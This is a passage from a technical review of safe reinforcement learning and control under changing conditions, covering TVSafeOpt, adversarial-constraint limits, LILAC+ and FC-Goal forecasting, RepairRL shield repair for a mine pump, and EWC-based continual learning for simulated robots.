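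Besides L(t), the proof needs a safe starting set, a bound on the differences between neighbouring settings, a known noise level and a bound on how irregular the unknown function is, which helps determine β. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) remarks that it isn't always clear how to set such quantities for a truly unknown function. It describes LoSBO, a variant of SafeOpt that relies instead on a known bound on how fast the function changes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the safety statement depends in practice on the choice and calibration of the kernel.

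When wear is gradual, engineers may be able to get a reasonable value of L(t) from maintenance records. But a replaced part or an overnight rule amendment can change the margin by more than L(t) in a single step. Suppose a setting has a margin of 0.15, L(t) is 0.05 and a new rule cuts the margin by 0.20. The true margin is now −0.05, but the algorithm subtracts only 0.05, gets 0.10 and allows the setting.

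A new measurement may not correct this, because the formula keeps the larger of its two terms. Even a measurement well below zero leaves the old estimate of 0.10 in place. Engineers could at least treat it as a warning if the most optimistic new estimate is lower than the pessimistic one carried over, since one of the assumptions is then probably wrong.

Because L can differ from step to step, engineers can enter a higher value for a night when they expect a change. With L = 0.20, the algorithm would drop every setting whose estimate was below 0.20 before that night. If the amendment only changes a number, it is simpler to subtract the announced difference from every margin, much as an operator gives a new threshold to a conditioned policy.

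### The synthetic test

Li and colleagues first compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt on an artificial problem with two adjustable settings. The safe combinations formed a disc of radius 1, whose centre moved one unit away and back every 50 steps. Both algorithms started with a single combination that was safe at first but unsafe by step 30.

SafeOpt continued to treat the starting combination as safe, whereas TVSafeOpt allowed for the possibility that it was not. At steps 30, 100 and 170, TVSafeOpt's safe sets lay inside the true disc and SafeOpt's did not. TVSafeOpt also had 77.3% lower cumulative regret, which is the total reward missed compared with the best possible choices.

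These results probably don't test the version that the theorem covers. In this problem, L would have to be about 0.38, because the safety function can change that much per step in a corner of the search area. The largest possible margin is 1, so even a combination at the centre of the disc would stay in the safe set for only one more step without new evidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are hard to estimate and describe a practical variant that allows any setting with a pessimistic estimate of at least zero. They list kernels for their experiments but no L(t), which suggests they used this variant.

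If so, old measurements lost influence only through the kernel, which lowers the correlation between margins as the time between them grows. For the synthetic safety function, margins at the same setting have a correlation of 0.61 when they are 15 steps apart and 0.14 at 30 steps. This discounting works if the kernel matches how fast the margin really changes, but it puts no firm limit on how far the margin can move.

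### The simulated compressor station

The second test simulated a station with three identical compressors working in parallel. Li and colleagues adapted the limits from published compressor maps and took the changing demand, pressure conditions and wear from data in a doctoral thesis. They did not run the algorithm on real compressors.

At each step, the algorithm chose one of 60 flow values for each compressor, which gives 216,000 combinations. The goal was to use as little power as possible. Each compressor had a lower and an upper flow limit, and a seventh constraint required the total flow to meet demand.

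In this simulation, wear affects only power consumption. A compressor with 5% degradation uses 1/0.95 times the normal power, or about 5.3% more. The limits move because pressure conditions and demand change. The test therefore doesn't include limits that move because of wear.

The researchers compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt and with approximate optimisation, a common method that replaces the curved limits on the compressor map with straight lines.

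| TVSafeOpt compared with | Unsafe settings in the safe set | Coverage of the truly safe region | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 73.9% lower | 40.0% lower | 74.9% higher |
| Approximate optimisation | 97.6% lower | 61.4% lower | 208.1% higher |

TVSafeOpt was clearly safer, but its safe set still included some unsafe settings, which the theorem would rule out with high probability. The first column counts settings the algorithm classified as safe, including those it never used, so it doesn't show how often the station would have broken a limit.

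TVSafeOpt's regret was about three times that of approximate optimisation. Li and colleagues attribute this to TVSafeOpt covering less of the safe region and to the best setting changing considerably between steps. Their proof that the algorithm finds a near-optimal setting applies only once conditions stop changing. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to TVSafeOpt, because the other methods could save power by using settings outside the limits.

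### When the safe set is empty

If no setting passes the test, TVSafeOpt terminates while the compressors are still running. The safe region may have disappeared, or the estimates may have become too pessimistic to confirm that any setting is safe. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases.

The station therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the algorithm, such as sending gas back to the compressor inlet to keep the flow up, or a controlled shutdown. Engineers have to check that the fallback still works on worn equipment. They also need to work out how a shutdown would affect customers, since the station still has to meet demand when the algorithm stops. Starting again requires a new set of settings known to be safe, because the original ones may no longer be safe.

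An earlier method, tested on quadcopters, returns to a backup policy when it detects a change and explores again from there. Li and colleagues warn that the trigger for this return may not work reliably during a change. TVSafeOpt doesn't need a trigger because its safe set shrinks even when no change is detected.

### Constraints that can vary arbitrarily

Without a bound like L(t), no algorithm can be guaranteed to perform well however the constraint changes. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) prove this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, even for a constraint that applies only to a long-run average. Their counterexample is a game with two actions and two conditions, which for a compressor station could be full or low output on mild or harsh days.

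| | Mild day | Harsh day |
|---|---|---|
| Full output | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Low output | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The operator chooses each day's output before learning the conditions, and the average penalty must not stay above zero in the long run. If half the days turn out harsh, full output every day would have been the best choice, because the penalties cancel out and the average reward is 1.

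Now suppose the days stay harsh until the operator's share of full-output days so far falls to three quarters. An equal number of mild days follows, and the cycle starts again. If the share never falls that far, the harsh days never end and the operator breaks the constraint, so the operator eventually has to choose low output more often.

For example, if the first 100 days are harsh and the next 100 are mild, the operator might choose full output on 75 of the harsh days and all of the mild ones. The total reward is 75 − 25 + 100 = 150. Full output throughout would have earned 200 and still met the constraint, but the operator could not have known that mild days would follow. Mannor and colleagues show that, whatever the operator does to satisfy the constraint, the average reward is at most 7/8 at the end of every cycle, below the ideal average of 1. When half the days are harsh, a strategy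 in this game can guarantee an average of at most 0.5.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) applies the same impossibility result to constrained Markov decision processes whose constraints change arbitrarily between episodes, so the result is also relevant to controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

Later algorithms do better because they face an easier comparison or a less hostile environment. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) compares its algorithm only with fixed actions that satisfy the constraint in every round. In the station example, the best such action is to mix full and low output equally, so that the expected penalty is zero even on harsh days. When half the days are harsh, this earns 0.25 on average, which is much easier to match than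 1.

Other work assumes that the constraints come at random from a fixed distribution. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) covers both cases with one algorithm. Over T rounds, its total regret grows no faster than about √T, and its total violation no faster than about √T times a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and that factor, both bounds are 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. The average violation therefore approaches zero, but the total can keep growing. That may be acceptable for an energy budget, but not for a pressure that could burst a pipe.

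*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes another compromise, in which algorithms keep total violations low but aim for only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, where ρ measures the margin by which some strategy can satisfy the constraints. With ρ = 0.25, the target is 20% of the best reward.

TVSafeOpt avoids the impossibility result in a different way, by using L(t) to rule out arbitrary changes. Any method that tracks a moving limit needs some assumption that restricts how the limit can change, and engineers have to decide which assumption fits their machine.

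### Forecasting conditions with LILAC+

Many changes follow patterns, so a controller can prepare for them, as a car can for the denser traffic of rush hour. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a safety layer that forecasts conditions and tightens constraints in advance. The paper tests it on a simulated car that must merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change.

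LILAC+ forecasts these conditions from how often one has followed another in the past. It then sets three kinds of constraint. The first adjusts requirements such as the gap to the car in front to the present and predicted traffic. The second tightens these requirements if conditions may change faster than the controller has recently been able to adapt. The third spreads what remains of a total safety budget over the remaining steps and allows less per step when the forecast is risky. A remaining budget of 10 over 100 steps gives 0.1 per step, and a high predicted risk might halve this to 0.05.

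In 30 runs under strongly changing conditions, a controller without constraints averaged 165.10 time steps with a violation. Fixed constraints reduced this by 97%, to 4.76, and LILAC+ reduced it by about another two thirds, to 1.55. The average reward was 177.56 without constraints, 119.48 with fixed constraints and 109.70 with LILAC+, which is 8% less than with fixed constraints. LILAC+ also kept slightly less clearance than the fixed constraints did, so its improvement didn't come simply from staying further away from other cars.

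The test's main weakness is that LILAC+ reads the current conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate how aggressive other drivers are, and Tomashevskiy cautions that inaccurate detection could produce the wrong constraints.

### Forecasts with calibrated uncertainty

A successor called FC-Goal removes this shortcut. In the version that Tomashevskiy tests, one neural network infers the conditions from the car's first few movements in each episode, and another forecasts how they will change. Conformal calibration, which AnySafe uses to set its image threshold, turns the forecast into a range of plausible conditions. A safety filter then simulates several manoeuvres and accepts only those that keep enough distance from other cars across this range. If none does, the car does something cautious instead, such as braking in its lane.

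The experiments used two standard learning algorithms with three random seeds each. The collision rates below are for conditions that had a 70% chance of staying the same from one episode to the next.

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on inferred conditions | 2.74% |
| With forecasts but no calibration | 2.03% |
| Complete method | 0.21% |

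Forecasting alone was only modestly better than inferring the present conditions. Adding calibration cut the remaining collisions by about 90%, so allowing for forecast errors seems to have mattered more than the forecast itself.

Tomashevskiy also tested the method on three road layouts not used in training. Collisions fell from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. Tomashevskiy reports a fall from 11.76% to 0.34% on a motorway, but these figures match the averages of the paper's detailed results for merging. The rows for merging and the motorway may have been swapped, in which case the motorway rate fell from 14.76% to 1.88%.

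If the method's ranges are correctly calibrated and the filter finds an acceptable manoeuvre, the car keeps its distance over the next n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq. Here α is the chance that the true conditions lie outside the predicted range, and q is the chance that the distance prediction is too optimistic at any one step. With n = 10, α = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the guarantee is 85%. Over 100 steps, the corresponding bound on the chance of failure is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For the guarantee to be useful over a whole journey, α and q would have to be far smaller.

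The guarantee also assumes that conditions follow a pattern the network can learn from the past. This may hold for traffic or seasonal demand, but a new law or an unexpected breakdown usually has no such pattern. The fallback may fail too, since braking while merging can cause a collision from behind.

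## Repairing a logical specification while the system runs: the mine pump

Unlike a forecast or a bound on the rate of change, a written record of what the engineers ruled out can help when one of those things happens. Software can use the record to detect the event and revise the controller's rules. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) present such a method, RepairRL, in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. It repairs shields, the safety filters that software builds from a specification in formal logic.

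The main example is a pump that drains a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, or the mine may flood. It must stay off when methane is present, because running it could cause an explosion. The engineers assume that high water and methane never occur together.

### Building the shield

Mohammed Alshiekh and others brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Such a shield works with any learning algorithm, but someone has to supply a model of when an action is unsafe. In RepairRL, this model consists of guarantees, which the controller must keep, and assumptions about its surroundings. For the mine pump they are

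$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Pumping rule:}\quad & \mathbf{G}(\text{high water}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\text{pump})\\
\text{Methane rule:}\quad & \mathbf{G}(\text{methane}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{pump})\\
\text{Drainage assumption:}\quad & \mathbf{G}\big((\mathbf{Y}\,\text{pump}\wedge\text{pump})\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{high water}\big)\\
\text{Separation assumption:}\quad & \mathbf{G}(\neg\text{high water}\vee\neg\text{methane})
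\end{aligned}$$

G means "at every moment", X means "at the next step" and Y means "at the previous step". So the drainage assumption is that two steps of pumping always bring the water down.

These formulas belong to GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. The time needed to build a controller from GR(1) formulas grows only polynomially with the number of states, although each additional true-or-false variable doubles that number. For unrestricted temporal logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

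The program that builds the shield treats the problem as a game. At each step, the environment sets the water and methane conditions within the assumptions, and the controller then switches the pump on or off. The program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can keep every guarantee whatever the environment does. This region resembles the area outside a backward reachable tube. The shield allows any action that keeps the system inside the region. When the water is high, it allows only pumping, and when methane is present, it allows only leaving the pump off. At other times the learned policy can choose either action, so it can pump in advance while electricity is cheap.

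### What happens when high water and methane coincide

If high water and methane occur together, the pumping rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the methane rule requires it to be off, so no action satisfies both. The building program did not account for this state because the separation assumption excluded it.

The specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". In logic, such a statement is true whenever an assumption fails. In that case, a controller that runs the pump when methane is present still satisfies the specification, and so does one that lets the mine flood. The pump's behavior depends on how a programmer handled the case in which the shield finds no permitted action.

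### How RepairRL repairs the specification

RepairRL checks the assumptions at every step. When high water and methane coincide, it pauses the policy and starts a repair.

A program called ILASP first looks for weaker assumptions that allow what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical formulas that fit given examples, in this case the record of events up to the violation. For the mine pump, the simplest solution is to delete the separation assumption.

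Another program, Spectra, then checks whether any controller can still keep all the guarantees. If one can, Spectra builds a new shield and the repair is finished. For the pump, no controller can, so Spectra returns a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. Here, the environment makes high water and methane occur at the same time.

ILASP uses the counter-strategy to weaken a guarantee, so that this sequence of events no longer counts as a failure. Several rounds may be necessary. Georgescu and colleagues leave the methane rule alone and weaken the pumping rule to

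$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{high water}\wedge\neg\text{methane})\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\text{pump}\big).$$

Spectra builds a new shield from the repaired specification, and the policy resumes with the same weights as before.

### What the soundness theorem proves

According to the soundness theorem, a sound repair has four properties. The new assumptions allow the observed violation, and they still allow everything the old ones allowed. Any behaviour that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones. Some controller can keep the new guarantees as long as the new assumptions hold. The machine's current state therefore lies in the new winning region, so the shield always has a permitted action when operation resumes.

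The theorem doesn't guarantee that the software will find a repair. RepairRL's procedure comes from *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023), which reports success in almost all of its benchmark cases. The new assumptions may also prove false, in which case the process starts again.

The theorem also does not require a repair to be useful. A shield that let the pump do anything would count as a valid repair, because a specification allowing all behaviour meets the same formal conditions, as Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*.

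### The mine pump experiment

In the simulated mine, between 0 and 2 units of water flow in at each step, and the pump removes 6. The water level counts as high at 10 or above. Electricity costs either 1 or 4, and the policy loses points for using electricity, for switching the pump and for high water. Methane and high water never occur together during training but can afterwards.

The table shows the results after training. Those for the shielded and unshielded policies are averages of ten training runs. Rewards are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

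| Controller | Reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Shield with the pumping rule only | −669 | 0% |
| Shield with the methane rule only | −814 | 0% |
| Shield with both rules, policy decides conflicts | −747 | 0% |
| RepairRL | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed program, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed program, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

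(The paper's description of the two single-rule shields swaps them, but its detailed results make clear which rule each one enforced.)

The shield with both rules left no permitted action in only about 1% of steps, but that caused a violation in every episode. RepairRL avoided violations at almost the same cost. It cost 25% less than the fixed program with the repaired specification, because that program pumps only when it has to and can't take advantage of cheap electricity.

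The 100% counts only violations of the *repaired* rules, since no controller could have kept the original ones when methane and high water coincided. A repair that weakened the methane rule instead would have scored badly on this test, even though it would have been equally sound under the theorem. The experiment therefore confirms that RepairRL enforces the chosen compromise, but doesn't test whether that compromise is right.

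### The Seaquest experiment

The other test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. During the test, consumption doubles once the oxygen level falls to 48.

A submarine at a depth of 40 needs ten moves to surface, so it needs 10 units of oxygen at the old rate or 20 at the new one. With 15 units left, it is inside the old winning region but outside the new one, just as the shuttle at 15 m/s was safe with good brakes but not with worn ones. The repaired assumption allows the submarine to use either one or two units per move. The researchers chose the level of 48 so that they would not have to weaken any guarantee.

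After the change, the shield built for the old rate failed in every episode. A more cautious shield that used only the oxygen level, not the depth, succeeded in about 1% of episodes. RepairRL and a shield built for the faster rate from the start both succeeded in every episode. RepairRL's average score was 59 and the shield's was 76, but with only five training runs each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

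RepairRL had scored 225 in training, so it lost almost three quarters of its score. A repaired shield keeps the submarine from running out of oxygen, but the policy still plays as it learned to play under the old conditions. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the policy may need retraining.

Their additional results weaken the case for shields in this game. Even without any repair, two standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also never ran out of oxygen after the change. However, a submarine can achieve this by staying near the surface, so it isn't necessarily a sign of good play.

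### How long a repair takes

Georgescu and colleagues give no repair times. They expect repairs to be fast enough to use during operation, but warn that the exchange between ILASP and Spectra can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

In a related method, described in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) keep the guarantees and look for a new skill that makes them achievable again. In their demonstration, a real robot was carrying a full cup to an assembly area when the cup unexpectedly emptied. The robot was not allowed to bring an empty cup there, and it had no skill for turning back halfway. The software relaxed the violated assumption in 0.4 seconds and took another 10.7 seconds to find a way back. After a different violation, it took 16 seconds to find a new skill and 1.1 seconds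 to build the new controller.

This search takes much longer on larger problems. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averaged 144 seconds with 37 variables but did not finish within 3,000 seconds in examples with 64 to 79. Without a time limit, one search ran for more than five hours and then crashed for lack of memory. The researchers therefore had a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, propose new skills and used formal logic to check them. When a proposal failed the check, the model received an explanation of the error and tried again, up to five times. This repaired the controller in 35 of 36 runs. A language model's mistakes matter less here than in translating traffic law, because the check rejects any proposal that doesn't make the specification achievable.

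The mine pump's basic specification has only three variables, so repairing it is presumably quick. The simulation is normally paused while the repair program runs, but a real mine would keep filling with water. At the highest simulated inflow, the water would rise from the high-water mark to the maximum level of 18 in four steps.

### Who chooses the hazard?

Weakening the pumping rule means accepting a risk of flooding to avoid a risk of explosion. That is probably the right choice, but it doesn't follow from the specification, which contains two rules of the same form and no information about which violation would be worse. Georgescu and colleagues supply that judgement by assuming that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. Without that assumption, a program could equally well have kept the pumping rule and required the pump to stay off only when there was methane and *no* high water.

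They defend automatic repair on the grounds that the changes are minimal and readable. Readability is an advantage over retraining, because an engineer who compares the two versions of the pumping rule will find one new condition, "and no methane", whereas a retrained network may differ in thousands of weights. But readable changes protect people only if someone reads them before they take effect, and RepairRL is designed to work without human intervention.

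The two possible repairs of the pump's rules can't be ranked by minimality either. One specification is weaker than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. Neither repair is weaker in this sense, because one requires the pump to be off when the hazards coincide and the other requires it to be on. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel develop criteria for preferring one repair to another and acknowledge that ordering some pairs requires more information about the designers' priorities.

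They also found that the 2023 procedure, which returns a single repair, can drop guarantees that it could have kept. One of its test cases is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two devices access to a shared data line. The arbiter must not grant access while the line is locked, and the engineers assumed that the line would never be locked. When a lock occurred, the procedure deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. It could have kept all the guarantees by assuming instead that a lock occurs only while neither device has access. Assuming that every lock eventually ends would also have kept them, but the procedure doesn't consider assumptions of that kind. The newer method considers many repairs and found ones that preserved every guarantee in all five of its case studies.

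However, preserving guarantees encourages optimistic assumptions. Observing one lock end is no evidence that all locks end. A comparable repair for the pump would assume that methane and high water coincide only if the pump has previously stood idle when it was free to run. The shield would then make the pump run whenever there was no methane, and both original rules could stay. But in the simulation, an empty mine can reach the high-water mark in five steps, and almost a third of methane episodes last at least that long. The new assumption would therefore eventually fail too, and the two rules would again contradict each other.

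### Human approval and a safe waiting state

Designers can partly address the problem by marking guarantees that the software may never weaken. For the pump, marking the methane rule would exclude the more dangerous repair. Designers can also work out likely repairs before deployment by deleting each assumption in turn, running the repair program and having the person responsible for safety approve the result. This works well for the pump's two assumptions, but the full Seaquest specification has 17, and deleting them two at a time gives 136 cases to check. Some product laws may require a new assessment for such changes anyway.

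For all other violations, the machine needs a safe state where it can wait for a person to decide. Meng and Kress-Gazit's robot stops and reports to the user if it finds no repair. They also describe an earlier method in which the user may add an assumption, such as that an obstacle will eventually move, and the robot waits until it does. A factory robot can usually stand still without causing harm, but the mine pump has no completely harmless state. The best choice is probably to turn the pump off, sound an alarm and get everyone out of the mine. Flooding would then threaten equipment rather than people, and there would be time to review a proposed repair. This procedure must be ready before the violation and not depend on the shield.

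In an extended version of the pump, Georgescu and colleagues add a guarantee that high water always eventually recedes. No controller can meet this guarantee if the methane never clears, so they also assume that periods of at least two methane-free steps in a row will keep recurring. No finite record can disprove this assumption, because the next such period could still come later. The monitor can only issue a warning after an unusually long wait, and the researchers prefer this to an automatic repair.

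### Changes the monitor can't detect

The monitor compares the assumptions with true-or-false values that other software derives from the sensors. If the methane sensor fails and always reports clean air, no assumption is violated and the shield lets the pump run while methane is present. The monitor also can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, like the one about the rocket's trajectory in the Ariane software.

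Even when the monitor detects a violation, the resulting repair can be useless. Suppose the pump wears out until it can no longer lower the water. This violates the drainage assumption, so RepairRL weakens or deletes that assumption. Spectra then confirms that a controller can still keep both rules, because they require only that the pump run, not that the water fall. The mine floods even though the repair succeeded. Every repair should therefore trigger an inspection of the equipment, even if it leaves all guarantees unchanged.

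Amending the law does not trigger a repair. Suppose the law requires the pump to stop when the air contains 1% methane, and the legislature lowers the limit to 0.5%. At 0.7%, the software still reports "no methane", the assumptions hold, and the shield permits an illegal action. Someone has to change the threshold. If the amendment adds a new duty, someone has to write a new guarantee, because RepairRL only weakens existing ones. Spectra can then check, before the new rule takes effect, whether any controller can obey it together with all the other rules.

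## Relearning after damage: simulated robots with a speed limit

RepairRL replaces the shield but leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the submarine in Seaquest stayed safe but scored far less than before. Filters that adapt without retraining have the same drawback. They can block an unsafe action, but a robot that has lost a leg also needs a new way to walk, which its policy has to learn. Further training risks catastrophic forgetting, and the policy may lose its ability to satisfy its constraints along with its other skills.

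### Catastrophic forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

A neural network uses mostly the same weights for everything it can do. Suppose a two-legged robot learns to run, loses its back leg and learns to crawl. The updates that improve its crawling also change weights that its running depended on, and the new training doesn't penalize it for running worse. When a mechanic replaces the leg, the robot can no longer run properly.

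One remedy is to store experience from the old condition and mix it into the new training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, object that the amount of stored experience has to grow with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), stores only the old weights and a measure of how important each one was. Many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so there is probably a good solution for the new task close to the old one. To find it, the training algorithm minimises

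$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2.$$

L_new is the ordinary training loss for the new task, which falls as the policy improves. θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i* is its value at the end of the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i is the weight's importance. To estimate it, the algorithm samples situations from the old task, measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the probability of the chosen action, and averages the squares of these effects.

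Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. With λ = 10, moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.5 adds 5 to the loss. The same move adds only 0.0125 for a weight of importance 0.01, so training mostly changes weights that mattered little before.

They trained one network on ten Atari games in turn and scored each game up to one point, which meant human-level play. The network's total stayed below 1 without EWC, but it learned several games with EWC. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on image-recognition tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

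F_i measures how much a weight influences the policy's actions, whether or not those actions were safe. If the policy has learned to exceed the speed limit, EWC therefore protects that behavior as well as it would protect staying within the limit.

### A cheetah, an ant and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting and safety together on three simulated benchmarks. In one, a cheetah with one front leg and one back leg earns reward for running far but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a fixed limit of 3.21 m/s. It trains for eight stages of a million time steps each: intact, without its back leg, intact, without its front leg, without its back leg, intact, without its front leg, and intact again. In another, a four-legged ant with a fixed limit of 2.62 m/s goes through the same stages, losing both back legs or both front legs.

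The damage is severe because smaller changes did not require a method against forgetting. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) report that when they changed only a robot's mass or friction, a single policy could handle every version.

In the third benchmark, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, which reaches 90 when the mug lies on its side.

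The researchers compared eight learning algorithms, with five random seeds each. Plain PPO ignores costs. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold, and CPPO-PID does the same by adjusting a penalty during training. "EWC alone" is PPO with the EWC penalty. The researchers' own Safe EWC also subtracts five points of reward per unit of cost.

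The table shows results for the cheetah, averaged over its three conditions, with standard deviations. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next visit to it, as a share of the reward gained by training in that condition.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 2,078.8 ± 559.2 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 ± 2,759.2 |
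| CPO | 1,536.3 ± 120.1 | 0.588 | 495.5 ± 109.6 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,487.8 ± 330.2 | 0.242 | 576.5 ± 280.5 |
| EWC alone | 2,036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 ± 240.6 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |

CPO kept its costs low, but between visits it lost well over half of what it had learned. EWC by itself forgot less but mostly failed to keep to the speed limit. Safe EWC had the lowest cost of all eight algorithms and the second-lowest forgetting. An algorithm that replays stored experience forgot the least (0.173), but its final reward was only 505, so it had learned little that it could forget.

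On the cheetah, Safe EWC's advantage over CPO in total cost could easily be due to chance, because its standard deviation is larger than its average. Safe EWC was clearly better on the intact cheetah, with a cost of 433 ± 138 compared with CPO's 832 ± 89, but it was worse on average without the front leg, at 359 ± 613 compared with 39 ± 39. In the 2025 experiment, the ranking for the same damage was reversed, with 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO. The evidence from the ant is firmer, because Safe EWC's cost was 312 ± 66 compared with CPO's 886 ± 86, and their rewards were almost equal.

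EWC's contribution on the cheetah is also doubtful, since EWC alone forgot exactly as much as plain PPO. The improvement to 0.180 came only with the penalty for speeding. Coursey and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a slower gait may simply be more consistent from one visit to the next. Testing PPO with the speeding penalty but without EWC would help settle this, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

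The researchers also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those of EWC alone to the last digit. They suspect that the cost term was too weak, but it more likely had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the direction of any update.

### Success and safety on the robot arm

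On the arm, Safe EWC succeeded in 14% of attempts and CPO in 85%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points for both. Safe EWC's total cost was lower, at 25,014 ± 23,110 compared with 68,818 ± 92,071, mostly because it did so little. It closed the tap 3% of the time and never closed the drawer. On the button task, Safe EWC was both less successful and less safe than CPO. It pushed the button in 39% of attempts, at a cost of 42,172, while CPO always pushed it, at a cost of 8,388.

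The weight of five points per unit of cost is probably the cause. Coursey and colleagues chose it for the running robots, which lose five points for each step above the speed limit, by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost that EWC alone had reached. On the arm, the policy loses 5 × 90 = 450 points for every step that a mug lies on its side, so it has a strong incentive to stay away from the mug and therefore from the target behind it.

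### Violations rise although the rule is the same

Violations rose at the start of each new stage for all the algorithms whose costs the researchers examined over time, even though the speed limit hadn't changed. This is probably because the policy learned only which joint movements kept one particular body below 3.21 m/s, and those movements produce a different speed when a leg is missing or has just come back.

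The arm's body stays the same, but its task changes. CPO's violations jumped when it first switched from the tap to the button, and again when it returned to the button. The first jump isn't necessarily forgetting, because CPO had never had to reach past a mug for a button. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because CPO had already learned to do this and had since trained on the drawer and the tap.

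Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should preserve safety explicitly. Their one attempt, a variant called CF-EWC, divides the importance calculated from each sample by one plus its cost. A sample with a cost of 9 counts only a tenth as much, so the weights behind the violation are freer to change. It hardly helped, and the total cost on the cheetah was still 6,293.5. The freed weights won't necessarily improve, because CF-EWC has no penalty for speeding that would push them towards a slower gait.

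### From the simulator to a real arm

The benchmark makes relearning easier than it would be in real use, because the algorithms are told when each change happens. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari network had to infer which game it was playing, and its score improved only modestly when it was given that information. That result may not apply here, because Atari games look different on the screen and an amended speed limit gives no such clue.

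The benchmark's constraints also apply only on average, and the algorithms that enforce a threshold are allowed a cost of 25 per episode. The simulated robots learned partly by breaking their limits, which could destroy a real machine.

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk by doing most of the learning in simulation. They first train a policy for an industrial robot arm under widely varying simulated conditions, then use EWC to keep it close to its original form while it adapts to the real arm. During adaptation they cut the permitted amount of safety violation to a tenth. The policy controls two joints and adapts to one target position at a time, in 100 attempts of up to ten seconds each, or at most about 17 minutes per target. The researchers report that it adapted to the real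 arm without losing its general abilities. However, their task is simple, and an attempt ends as soon as a joint reaches its rotation limit, so violations do little harm.

Even a small risk adds up if a robot keeps relearning. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the risk bounds for individual rounds must be added together. If each round has at most a 1% probability of a physical violation, the bound for 20 rounds is 20%. Each round's bound must also stay valid as the hardware wears. Going back to an earlier policy is not a complete safeguard, because it can't reverse a mechanical fault.

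### SafeAdapt: a box around the old weights

EWC penalizes changes to the weights, but a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a fixed boundary. Its method, SafeAdapt, calculates how far the weights can move while the policy is still certain to be safe on the old task, and keeps training within that range.

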